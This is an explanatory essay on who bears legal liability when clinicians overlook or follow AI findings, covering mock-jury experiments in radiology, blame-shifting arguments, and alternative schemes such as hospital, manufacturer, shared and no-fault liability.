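When a clinician misses something that an AI flagged, American law may leave it to a jury to decide whether she took reasonable care. Few juries have done so yet, so researchers have presented hypothetical cases to members of the public instead. Participants judged a radiologist more harshly if she contradicted a correct AI than if she made the same mistake without AI.

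### Why researchers invent cases

Lawsuits lag behind technology. In Cook County, Illinois, the first suit over an ultrasound scan came more than ten years after the technology arrived, according to figures cited in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. The gap was eight years for CT and four for MRI, so it may be shorter for AI. But most malpractice cases settle out of the public record, and the rest take years to litigate, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out. Experiments on how jurors judge clinicians can also help with settlements, because parties negotiate based on what a jury would probably decide, as Tobia and colleagues note.

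Participants in these experiments read a short scenario online and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts under cross-examination and deliberate before reaching a verdict. Deliberation might correct a first impression or harden it. Most of the participants were also American, and in England judges decide clinical negligence claims without a jury.

In the main experiments, more than half of the participants sided with the patient even when the scenario mentioned no AI, but American doctors win most malpractice cases that go to trial. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of verdicts. The differences between groups are more informative, because participants were randomly assigned to a version of the scenario.

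### A missed bleed and a missed tumour

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues published the best-known experiments in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 adults living in the United States. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 of them read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the other 682 read about one who missed lung cancer. The bleed left the patient with irreversible brain damage, and the patient with cancer died.

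The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of each case and asked them all one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). A "no" counted as siding with the patient. The table shows results for four of the versions.

| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
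|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also found nothing, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the AI correctly flagged the abnormality, the share of jurors siding with the patient was higher than with no AI, by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. Agreeing with the AI did not clearly protect the radiologist, because the small differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

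In the fifth version, the AI found the abnormality, but participants learned that half of its positive results were wrong. This made them less likely to side with the patient. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people may think of AI as "magic" and may feel more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes.

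That explanation fits the 50 per cent figure better than the 1 per cent figure, which makes the AI look very reliable. Participants who read the 1 per cent figure may have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such a good tool missed it. The figure could have misled them, since even a poor tool can have a rate that low when few patients have a bleed. The effect is less certain for lung cancer, where a gap of seven points between groups of roughly 136 people could be due to chance.

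Bernstein and colleagues call the extra blame an "AI penalty", but it may not be a bias. A flag shows the radiologist where to look, so a court can properly expect more of her once she has seen it. Participants may also have taken the AI's finding as evidence that the bleed was visible. The experiment shows that a correct flag makes people more critical, but it does not show whether they are more critical than the law requires.

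Hindsight probably adds to the effect. Leonard Berlin, the radiologist who compiled the Cook County figures, wrote that once jurors can see an abnormality, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a specialist for missing it. An AI's box around the abnormality makes it easier for jurors to see, and they never see the many other boxes that the defendant rightly dismissed.

### Reading the scan twice

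The same group's next study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's way of working makes a difference. In the study's case, a 50-year-old arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors needed to rule out a bleed before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but makes bleeding worse. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the drug caused irreversible damage.

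AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports how participants judged two versions of a case in which a radiologist misread a scan. When she read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient. When she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times, only 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) did, which was close to the result when no AI was involved.

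The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so participants were judging how carefully the radiologist had worked, much as jurors must in a negligence case. The study does not show which part of the double reading helped the radiologist. Participants may have valued her independent first opinion, or simply thought that two looks were better than one. The difference matters to hospitals because a second look at flagged scans takes far less time than a separate first reading of every scan. The study also did not test a double reading in which the AI also misses the bleed.

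In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes the choice as a trade-off between reading time and legal risk that each practice has to weigh for itself. The evidence that reading the scan before seeing the AI's result improves diagnosis is limited, so a hospital that adopts this method could reduce its liability without catching more bleeds.

### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

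In the first experiment on the subject, which concerned treatment, Tobia and colleagues gave a national sample of American adults the ovarian cancer case in March 2020. In that case, an AI recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as high, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the decision, with higher scores favouring the doctor.

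Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. German courts usually rely on court-appointed experts, so the researchers also recruited 248 doctors from German hospitals to stand in for them.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
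| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected for the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected for the high dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

A doctor who rejected standard advice was rated lowest in every group, partly because she had also given five times the usual dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effect of the AI's advice from that of the treatment. Among Americans in 2020, the AI's support raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points at either dose. By 2023 the increase was 0.42 points. The general pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but Americans gave the AI's opinion much less weight. Their attitudes may have changed, or differences in recruitment and wording may explain part of the drop.

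German doctors were more lenient towards their fictional colleague than American laypeople were. They also rated accepting the high dose as favourably as accepting the standard one, which suggests that a medical expert could be more receptive to unusual AI advice than a jury. A single chemotherapy case is weak evidence for that, and the doctors came from academic hospitals, where staff may have more experience with AI.

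All of these versions included the AI, so they can't show whether its agreement protects a doctor or its disagreement harms her. Bernstein's experiments also tested a version without AI, and they found that the harm came from disagreement. Diagnosis may also differ from treatment, because a doctor who rejects an unusual dose can point to the standard one, while a radiologist who rejects a correct flag can point only to her own reading.

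### Why blame may settle on the clinician

In a 2025 Viewpoint in *JAMA Health Forum*, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argue that blame shifts to clinicians because people see them as controlling the AI. They conclude that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" (quoted in Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*) and cite research in which people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

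The three argue that doctors have to avoid both relying on wrong advice and ignoring good advice, often without knowing how the AI reached its answer. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) quotes Myers calling this an "almost superhuman" burden. They predict that liability will fall on whoever society blames, according to McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), and that the pressure could cause hesitation, burnout and even more errors. They want hospitals to give doctors guidelines for evaluating AI advice, track which uses of AI work and offer practice in simulations.

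Bernstein's experiments can't test whether blame shifts between parties, because participants could judge only the radiologist. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) comes closer. Its 199 American participants read two scenarios about generative AI and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the organisation that deployed the system and the AI itself. A third assigned some fault to the AI. When the researchers explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, those participants often moved the AI's share to the user and the victim.

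If jurors did the same in a medical case, that would support the Viewpoint, because the user would be the clinician. The victim would be the patient, whose compensation could fall if a jury blamed her. Jurors seem unlikely to blame an unconscious patient in a scanner, but more likely to blame someone who renewed a prescription through an AI service and left a drug off the form.

Other evidence is mixed. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises surveys in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible, while physicians more often name developers and institutions. It also cites experimental work in which participants blamed institutions more after an incident involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent of radiologists expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for an AI's bad outcome, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing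 responsibility with the manufacturer.

The Viewpoint is persuasive about whom people will accuse first, but less so in its claim that the shift in blame is "undue", because clinicians differ in how much control they have. A radiologist who can open the scan and reject the AI's flag controls the decision, while a doctor who receives an unexplained risk score may have very little control over it.

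### Defensive testing and reluctance to override

Bernstein worries that the AI penalty will encourage defensive medicine, tests or treatment that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. His colleague Grayson Baird told Penn State that radiologists have a strong incentive to agree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against" them. *Explainability matters* (2025), a theoretical paper, similarly concludes that following the AI appears legally safer.

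These are predictions about clinicians, but the mock-jury experiments measured laypeople's opinions. To confirm them, researchers would have to show that doctors know about the penalty and change their decisions because of it. Interviews in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) provide a little support, as the ten physicians described existing defensive habits, such as consulting other specialists before prescribing. But all ten also worried that relying too heavily on AI could be negligent, so fear of lawsuits can also discourage doctors from agreeing with it.

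The most direct evidence comes from *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study in which six radiologists decided whether chest X-rays needed a follow-up CT scan. Without AI, they recommended an unnecessary scan in 51.4 per cent of cases. When the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, this rose to 80.5 per cent if they believed the AI's results would be deleted, and to 86.0 per cent if they believed the results would stay in the patient's file. Expecting a permanent record seems to have made them slightly more cautious, but the wrong advice had a much larger effect. The radiologists were not treating real patients and could not be sued.

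Clinicians still override many medication alerts, so fear of liability has not made them follow every one. Defensive testing is more plausible for a radiologist, who can order another scan without openly accepting or rejecting the AI's finding. In the earlier head CT calculation, a careful radiologist who ordered another scan for each of the 96 flags she would otherwise dismiss would find one more bleed. Some hospitals might think that worthwhile, but the other 95 patients would face extra waiting, anxiety and perhaps radiation.

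In the stroke case, a cautious report could harm the patient. If the radiologist reports a nonexistent bleed only because the AI flagged one, doctors may withhold t-PA from a patient who needs it, and that patient could be left disabled. Bernstein's published scenarios all concern missed abnormalities, so they don't show how jurors would judge a radiologist who deferred to a false alarm.

### The AI's output as evidence

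Jurors can react to an AI flag only if someone kept it and the judge lets them see it. Some hospitals keep permanent records of AI findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, while others may keep only the radiologist's report. One physician interviewed about legal concerns was unsure how documenting whether she accepted or rejected AI advice would affect her liability.

The uncertainty is understandable, because the same record can help either side. A patient may need the flag to prove that the radiologist had a warning. The radiologist may need the log to prove that she read the scan before opening the AI's result, the practice that made mock jurors more lenient. A system that stores the flag but not her first reading would keep only the evidence against her.

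Deleting the output is a risky way to avoid the problem. If an American court finds that a hospital deliberately destroyed evidence to keep it from a patient, the court can let the jury assume the evidence was unfavourable. Routine deletion under a policy adopted before any dispute is easier to defend, but it also deprives careful radiologists of their records.

American judges can exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. A radiologist would struggle to exclude an AI flag that she saw at the time, since it bears directly on what a reasonable colleague would have done next. By contrast, if the patient's lawyer later runs the scan through an AI that the hospital never used, a positive result would at most suggest that a bleed was detectable, not that the radiologist knew about it. The court would also first need good reason to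 think that the program was reliable for that purpose. Jurors might still treat the result like a warning she had ignored.

Error rates may be the most valuable evidence for the defence, but the parties will argue about which rate applies. The manufacturer's figure may come from tests on different scanners and healthier patients. The hospital's figure is more relevant if someone has checked the AI's results against final diagnoses, and an expert would probably have to explain it. Participants in the experiments received a single undisputed rate.

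Disagreement in the record may also affect whether patients complain. EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography* describes a survey of 600 women at two centres in Milan, who read hypothetical mammography reports. Their trust fell when the AI and the radiologist disagreed, though the results suggested that an explanation alongside the AI's finding could help maintain it. A hospital that shows patients the AI's output could therefore include the radiologist's reason for disagreeing. This would also give the radiologist a record made before anyone knew the outcome.

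## Whether a negligent supervisor should be liable

Few people argue that a radiologist who signs an AI's report without opening the scan has done nothing wrong. People disagree about who counts as careless when a hospital and a developer have set the conditions of her work, and about whether a patient's compensation should depend on who was careless. A finding of negligence gets the patient compensated, marks the clinician as at fault and, in some countries, makes her pay part of the compensation. Someone can want the patient compensated without wanting the radiologist blamed or made to pay.

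### The case for holding the clinician liable

Patients' lawyers care most about redress. APIL, an association of British injury lawyers, calls in *Law on AI must be changed to protect injured people* (2026) for an urgent change in the law so that patients can claim when faulty AI injures them. Until that happens, the clinician's own mistake is often the only thing a patient can prove. The scan and an expert may be enough to prove the mistake, whereas a claim about the software may require the developer's test data. Abolishing the clinician's liability would also remove the hospital's vicarious liability, which depends on the clinician being at fault.

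Liability also gives clinicians a reason to check. A signed report looks the same whether the radiologist studied the scan or clicked through it, so her managers may not know which she did. Rechecking every flag takes time, and a tired radiologist will be tempted to skip it. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who feel they must justify their conduct may try harder to understand the case.

The third argument comes from medical ethics. Omeljančiuk and colleagues rely on the physician Edmund Pellegrino's idea of the "act of profession", a clinician's public promise to use her knowledge for the good of the sick. An AI cannot make such a promise or understand that it has broken one, so the clinician cannot transfer her accountability to it. Berz also wants the clinician to remain legally accountable, while those who design, approve and endorse the AI take on more of the burden of justifying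 its use.

The best reply is that blame requires control. Sterz and colleagues hold that the power, knowledge and self-control an effective overseer needs also make her morally responsible. They warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to let her make a difference. An override button comes close to being one if the hospital's schedule leaves her no time to decide when to press it. They do not offer their account as a blueprint for the law, but it shows that the ethical argument assumes the overseer has real control. Omeljančiuk and colleagues attach similar conditions to their own argument, including real clinical authority and a ban on forcing clinicians to follow the AI.

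The deterrence argument also has gaps. Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 American studies in *JAMA* in 2020 and found little evidence that a greater risk of malpractice liability improves care. A radiologist cannot respond to that risk by reducing her own caseload. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can even make oversight worse if she has to file a report whenever she overrides the AI and would struggle to explain her reasons. A hospital could partly avoid this problem by asking for the same short note whether she agrees or disagrees with the AI.

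None of this excuses a radiologist who had the time, the scan and the authority to act on it. The reply refutes the view that whoever signs should always be liable for the result, but negligence law doesn't go that far anyway.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who operate automated systems can similarly absorb blame, but this protects the technology and its makers and harms the operators.

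One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. The accident began with a blocked pipe, and managers had known about problems with that pipe for weeks. The presidential commission described these wider failures but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

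*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to medicine. The term is an analogy with a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, listed himself as "a potential liability sink" in the paper's declaration of interests.

In one example, an AI recommends starting a diabetic patient on insulin. The doctor may not know that the AI is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make her doubt her own assessment. She can treat it like a knowledgeable colleague or make up her own mind and largely ignore it. Forming a view before she sees the recommendation helps only if her view matches it, because otherwise she faces the same choice.

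If the patient is harmed, the doctor is a "softer target" than the developer, because a claim against her needs less evidence and her employer can afford to pay. Clinicians involved in serious errors can become depressed, develop post-traumatic stress or even die by suicide. Many also learn from such errors, but learning is harder when nobody can explain what the AI did. Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to respond by switching the AI off.

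A careful clinician already has a defence in negligence law. She may still face the strain of being sued and the risk that a court misjudges her. These are serious problems, but they do not show that a careless clinician should escape liability.

The choice that Lawton and colleagues describe is also too stark for many imaging tools. A radiologist who doubts a flag can look at the scan again, so the liability-sink argument is stronger for an unexplained risk score than for the head CT tool. Lawton and colleagues themselves regard most current radiology AI as close to the designs they prefer, in which the software informs a clinician without making the decision. A tool of this kind for diabetes might predict blood test results and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and leave the doctor and patient to choose.

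Elish's article opens with a 2018 case in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and found that its software had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The outcome fits Elish's prediction about who takes the blame, but the case also shows that someone in a crumple zone can be careless.

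### Laws that add a person and stop there

Some critics blame the legislators who require oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests people often can't do. He argues that such rules make flawed systems look safe and shift blame from agency leaders and vendors to frontline staff. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works and submit both to public review before adopting it. A hospital could gather similar evidence by planting errors among the scans on its night list and counting how many its radiologists catch.

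In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call a related mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators make this mistake when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume the pair will have the strengths of both. The combination can fail in ways that neither would alone, for example when the machine hands over control too late.

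Crootof and colleagues distinguish several reasons for keeping a person involved. That person might correct errors, explain decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, slow the process down or simply be someone to hold responsible. These roles need different conditions. A radiologist correcting errors needs enough time to read the scans, while a doctor explaining a decision needs to understand it and talk to the patient. If a law does not specify the role, a hospital can appoint someone who fills none of them and still claim to have a human in the loop.

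They accept that a clinician may fairly be responsible for the final decision if she has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. They want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, the way lawmakers regulate railways and nuclear reactors. American rail law, for instance, limits how long train crews may work, but the EU's AI Act has no comparable limit on caseloads.

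The AI Act has improved since Crootof and colleagues criticised its 2021 draft. Article 26 now covers how hospitals prepare and support their overseers, although it does not yet apply. Their objection is also no reason to give up on human checks, since clinicians in the knee MRI experiment corrected about ten times as many AI errors as they introduced. Green wrote about government decisions such as awarding benefits, where it may never become clear who was right. In radiology, a later scan or operation often settles the question, so hospitals are better placed than most agencies to produce the evidence he wants.

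### Who else could pay

**Hospital liability.** The patient could claim against the hospital for unsafe care without showing which employee was at fault. The hospital or its insurer would pay, which puts the cost on the organisation that chooses the tool, trains the staff and sets the caseload. This gives the hospital a reason to find out how many scans a person can safely check. However, the hospital cannot repair the software, and patients of a self-employed dermatologist have no hospital to claim against. Some proposals go further and make the organisation liable even if everybody was careful. Sie objects in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* that tort law redresses wrongs, so a patient has no claim in tort if nobody breached a duty to her. That objection does not apply to a hospital that set an impossible workload, because it breached a duty.

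**Manufacturer liability.** *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes to shift liability from the person using the AI to its developers, partly because contracts and distance from the injury now make it hard for patients to recover damages from developers. The developer would pay and presumably raise its prices. It can correct a fault once for thousands of hospitals, so it is the right party to deter when the software is defective. But if a head CT tool found a bleed and the radiologist dismissed it, making the developer pay would do little to improve the software. A developer that had to pay for every missed bleed would also be insuring hospitals against their own staffing decisions, and might stop selling to hospitals with poor scanners.

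Under shared liability, everyone who contributed to the harm would pay according to how much control they had, which is close to what the American Medical Association wants. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, argue that decision-support software works as a co-decision-maker, so it would be unreasonable for the doctor to carry the whole burden. Sharing liability would give each party a reason to improve what it controls. But that control would have to be measured, and Giorgetti and colleagues concede that it is unclear which factors should count or how to weigh them. Patients could also wait years while the defendants argue, unless the law lets patients collect the full amount from one defendant first.

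Sharing liability also depends on good records. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) analyses an AI that acts as the doctor, so it is more relevant to Doctronic's prescription renewals than to the head CT tool. If a patient is injured after renewing a prescription, strong liability for the AI's faults works well when the records can distinguish an AI error from the patient's failure to follow instructions and the natural course of the disease. When they cannot, a payment that deters carelessness by the AI's owner also protects patients from the consequences of their own choices. Chan adds that developers can design the records on which their future liability depends. For example, the CT tool's developer could decide whether the log shows how long the radiologist had the images open.

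Pooling the risk would be a cheaper way to share liability. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham for clinicians and developers to pay into an insurance scheme, with contributions based on actuarial estimates. Patients could receive compensation without a long dispute over how to divide liability. However, clinicians and developers would have only a weak incentive to take care unless those with poor records paid more.

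The law could create a safe harbour for clinicians who follow an approved protocol. For the head CT tool, the protocol might require a radiologist to read the scan before seeing the AI's result, look again at every flag and note why she dismissed it. She would know what the law expected of her, and could point to the protocol if her manager wanted her to work faster. The hospital or developer would pay if it was at fault. Otherwise the patient would bear the loss, which is the safe harbour's main weakness. A radiologist could also complete every step and still read the scan badly, and a software update could make the protocol obsolete. In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in several specialties, including radiology, use compliance with guidelines as a defence, but they hardly ever did. A better design would protect the clinician personally while leaving the hospital liable for her carelessness.

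A public no-fault scheme could pay patients without deciding whether anyone was negligent. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, see the arrival of AI as a further reason to prefer such a scheme to negligence claims. Sie proposes a programme for injuries from medical AI based on the American vaccine injury programme, which is funded by a tax on each dose.

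Since 1974, New Zealand has had a general accident scheme, funded by levies and taxes, that can replace up to 80 per cent of an injured person's lost earnings. In return, patients cannot sue for compensatory damages for injuries it covers. Public health authorities mostly finance the patient injury schemes in Denmark and Sweden, and Swedish patients keep the right to sue. Doctors can admit mistakes more easily under these schemes because compensation does not depend on blaming them, and other bodies handle discipline.

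No-fault schemes still have to separate injuries caused by health care from those caused by disease, which is difficult when someone misses a bleed. New Zealand covers failures to diagnose or treat, but its Court of Appeal held in *Accident Compensation Corporation v Adlam* (2017) that a "failure" to treat means falling short of some objective standard. Denmark compensates patients if an experienced specialist would have acted differently and avoided the injury. This is more generous than negligence law, because an ordinary competent radiologist may miss a bleed that an experienced specialist would see. Denmark also covers failures of technical equipment. A software update that stopped the tool working would seem to qualify, but it is less clear whether a miss within the tool's expected error rate would. A no-fault scheme would also give hospitals little financial reason to reduce unsafe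 caseloads if they all contributed the same amount regardless of their records.

### A model of how much courts will let a company pledge

Companies that sell AI-assisted work can also promise in advance to pay for failed oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how large a promised payment courts will enforce. This "penalty ceiling" is a multiple of the client's actual loss. It applies to contracts between businesses and does not cap regulatory fines or the damages that a clinician owes a patient.

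Suppose a company uses AI to read a hospital's scans overnight and says that skilled radiologists check the results. The hospital cannot tell from the reports whether this is true, and the radiologists' skill may fade because the AI is usually right. So the company pledges to pay a set sum whenever the hospital proves that a report was wrong. A company with good radiologists expects to pay rarely, but if the sum is large enough, one that approves everything would expect to pay too often to afford the same pledge. Hospitals can then tell from the pledge which company has real oversight.

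The sum has to exceed the loss because the hospital cannot prove every error. Bauer assumes that it can prove 78 per cent of errors in remotely read scans, and fewer if the person checking the work relies on the same underlying AI model that produced it. If sharing a model reduces the figure by 40 per cent, the hospital can prove about 47 per cent of errors (0.78 × 0.6). The sum pledged must then be about 2.1 times the loss (1 ÷ 0.47) so that payments for proven errors also cover the unproven ones.

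English courts refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest. Bauer makes three assumptions about how they would treat these pledges:

- A court accepts that keeping human oversight in working order is a legitimate interest, but only if a pledge of this type would really distinguish good companies from bad ones.
- If the court accepts the interest, it enforces up to four times the loss. Bauer takes that figure from a case in which the courts upheld a default interest rate four times the normal one. Otherwise, the court enforces only the loss itself.
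- Contracts differ in the multiple they need, from about 1.5 to 3.2.

Let *m* be the multiple that companies and clients expect courts to enforce, and let *F*(*m*) be the share of contracts for which *m* is large enough. Courts then enforce an average multiple of 1 + 3 × *F*(*m*), which becomes the next expectation.

In this model, courts protect pledges that work, but a pledge works only if people already expect courts to enforce it. If everyone expects a multiple of 1, no pledge works, so courts see no interest to protect and the multiple stays at 1. If everyone expects 2, the pledge works for 46 per cent of contracts, and the expectation rises to 2.38, then to about 3.1, and settles at 4. If everyone expects 1.6, the pledge works for only 8 per cent of contracts, and the expectation falls to 1.2 and then to 1. The tipping point is 1.77.

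A shortage of insurance can push the market below the tipping point. If companies can afford to pay only 1.5 times the loss because insurers exclude AI, most pledges stop working and courts stop recognising them. If the shortage lasts long enough, the ceiling stays at 1 even after insurance returns. In Bauer's calibration, the ceiling is always 1 in the United States and Austria, but could settle at either 1 or 4 in England.

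Bauer acknowledges that no known judgment has recognised the interest on which the model depends, and that one ruling against it would leave England in the same position as the United States. The model's values are calibrated rather than measured. A computer has checked the proofs of the model's core, but this check cannot show that judges behave as the model assumes. Companies could also avoid the penalty rule, for example by writing the pledge as a price adjustment.

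The model fits only a small part of medicine. It could help a hospital negotiate with an outside reading company, but an employed radiologist makes no such pledge, and the patient is not a party to the contract. Because even competent radiologists miss some faint bleeds, a fair pledge should cover only errors that a competent reader would have caught, which are harder to prove. If the hospital could prove only a quarter of them, the company would have to pledge four times the loss, the most that Bauer's English court would enforce.

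### Two supervisors

The radiologist in the earlier example had only ten scans to read on a quiet night, and she closed the head CT tool's correct warning after two seconds. Suppose the tool gave the bleed a high probability, and she reported the scan as normal without looking at the spot.

At another hospital, managers decide that the AI is good enough to need only a quick check. They give a radiologist three hours to approve 900 scans that the tool has cleared, or 12 seconds each. She approves one with a bleed that she would have seen if she had read the scan properly. Both patients suffer brain damage that prompt treatment would have prevented.

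| Rule | Quiet night, flag ignored | Twelve seconds per scan |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence law, employed radiologist | Hospital pays because she was at fault | Hospital pays for her fault, its own or both |
| Hospital liability | Hospital pays | Hospital pays |
| Manufacturer liability | Manufacturer probably pays nothing, since the tool worked | Manufacturer pays if the tool was defective |
| Shared by control | Her share is the largest | The hospital's share is the largest |
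| Safe harbour | No protection, because she broke the protocol | Protection only if the protocol allowed such a quick check, which it should not |
| No-fault scheme | Scheme pays if the injury qualifies; a regulator may discipline her | Scheme pays if the injury qualifies; a regulator should examine the hospital |

On the quiet night, the radiologist had the power, information, judgment and time that Crootof and colleagues require. Lawton and colleagues' argument does not help her either, because she could have checked the AI's finding herself. Frequent false alarms might explain why she closed the warning and would be a reason to improve the tool, but a second look would have taken half a minute. Supporters of no-fault compensation would pay the patient without a finding against her and leave her conduct to the regulator, without having to call it acceptable.

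The hospital with the 12-second checks closely resembles a clinic imagined by Giorgetti and colleagues, which makes its doctors mere "controllers" of an accurate AI and gives them more patients because checking is supposed to be quick. They predict that most doctors there would end up accepting whatever the AI suggests. Defenders of professional responsibility can agree that the hospital is mainly to blame, since they too require that the doctor have real authority over the decision. Unless the tool was safe enough to clear scans alone, in which case the hospital did not need the radiologist's signature, the radiologist needed more than 12 seconds for each check.

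It is harder to say whether the supervising doctor should share the blame. By signing, she told other doctors that someone had read the scan, though she knew that nobody really had. A self-employed specialist who accepted the work for a fee per scan could have refused it, and it seems fair to hold her partly liable. A trainee who would have risked her job by refusing had much less choice. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the English Court of Appeal would not lower the standard of care for an inexperienced doctor, but it cleared him because he had asked a senior colleague to check his work. By analogy, a trainee who told her managers that the list was unsafe but was ordered to continue has a good argument that the fault is theirs. If she said nothing, her position is weaker, though the hospital still designed the list.

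Under each position, therefore, the quiet-night radiologist would be accountable in some way, and the other hospital could not use its radiologist's signature as an excuse. The positions differ when the AI and a careful radiologist both miss a bleed that no ordinary competent reader would have seen. The patient gets nothing under negligence law, and Sie thinks tort law is right not to compensate her. She could get compensation under strict manufacturer liability only if she proved a defect. Denmark's scheme might pay if an experienced specialist would have found the bleed. Otherwise, she would probably have to rely on ordinary health care and disability benefits.
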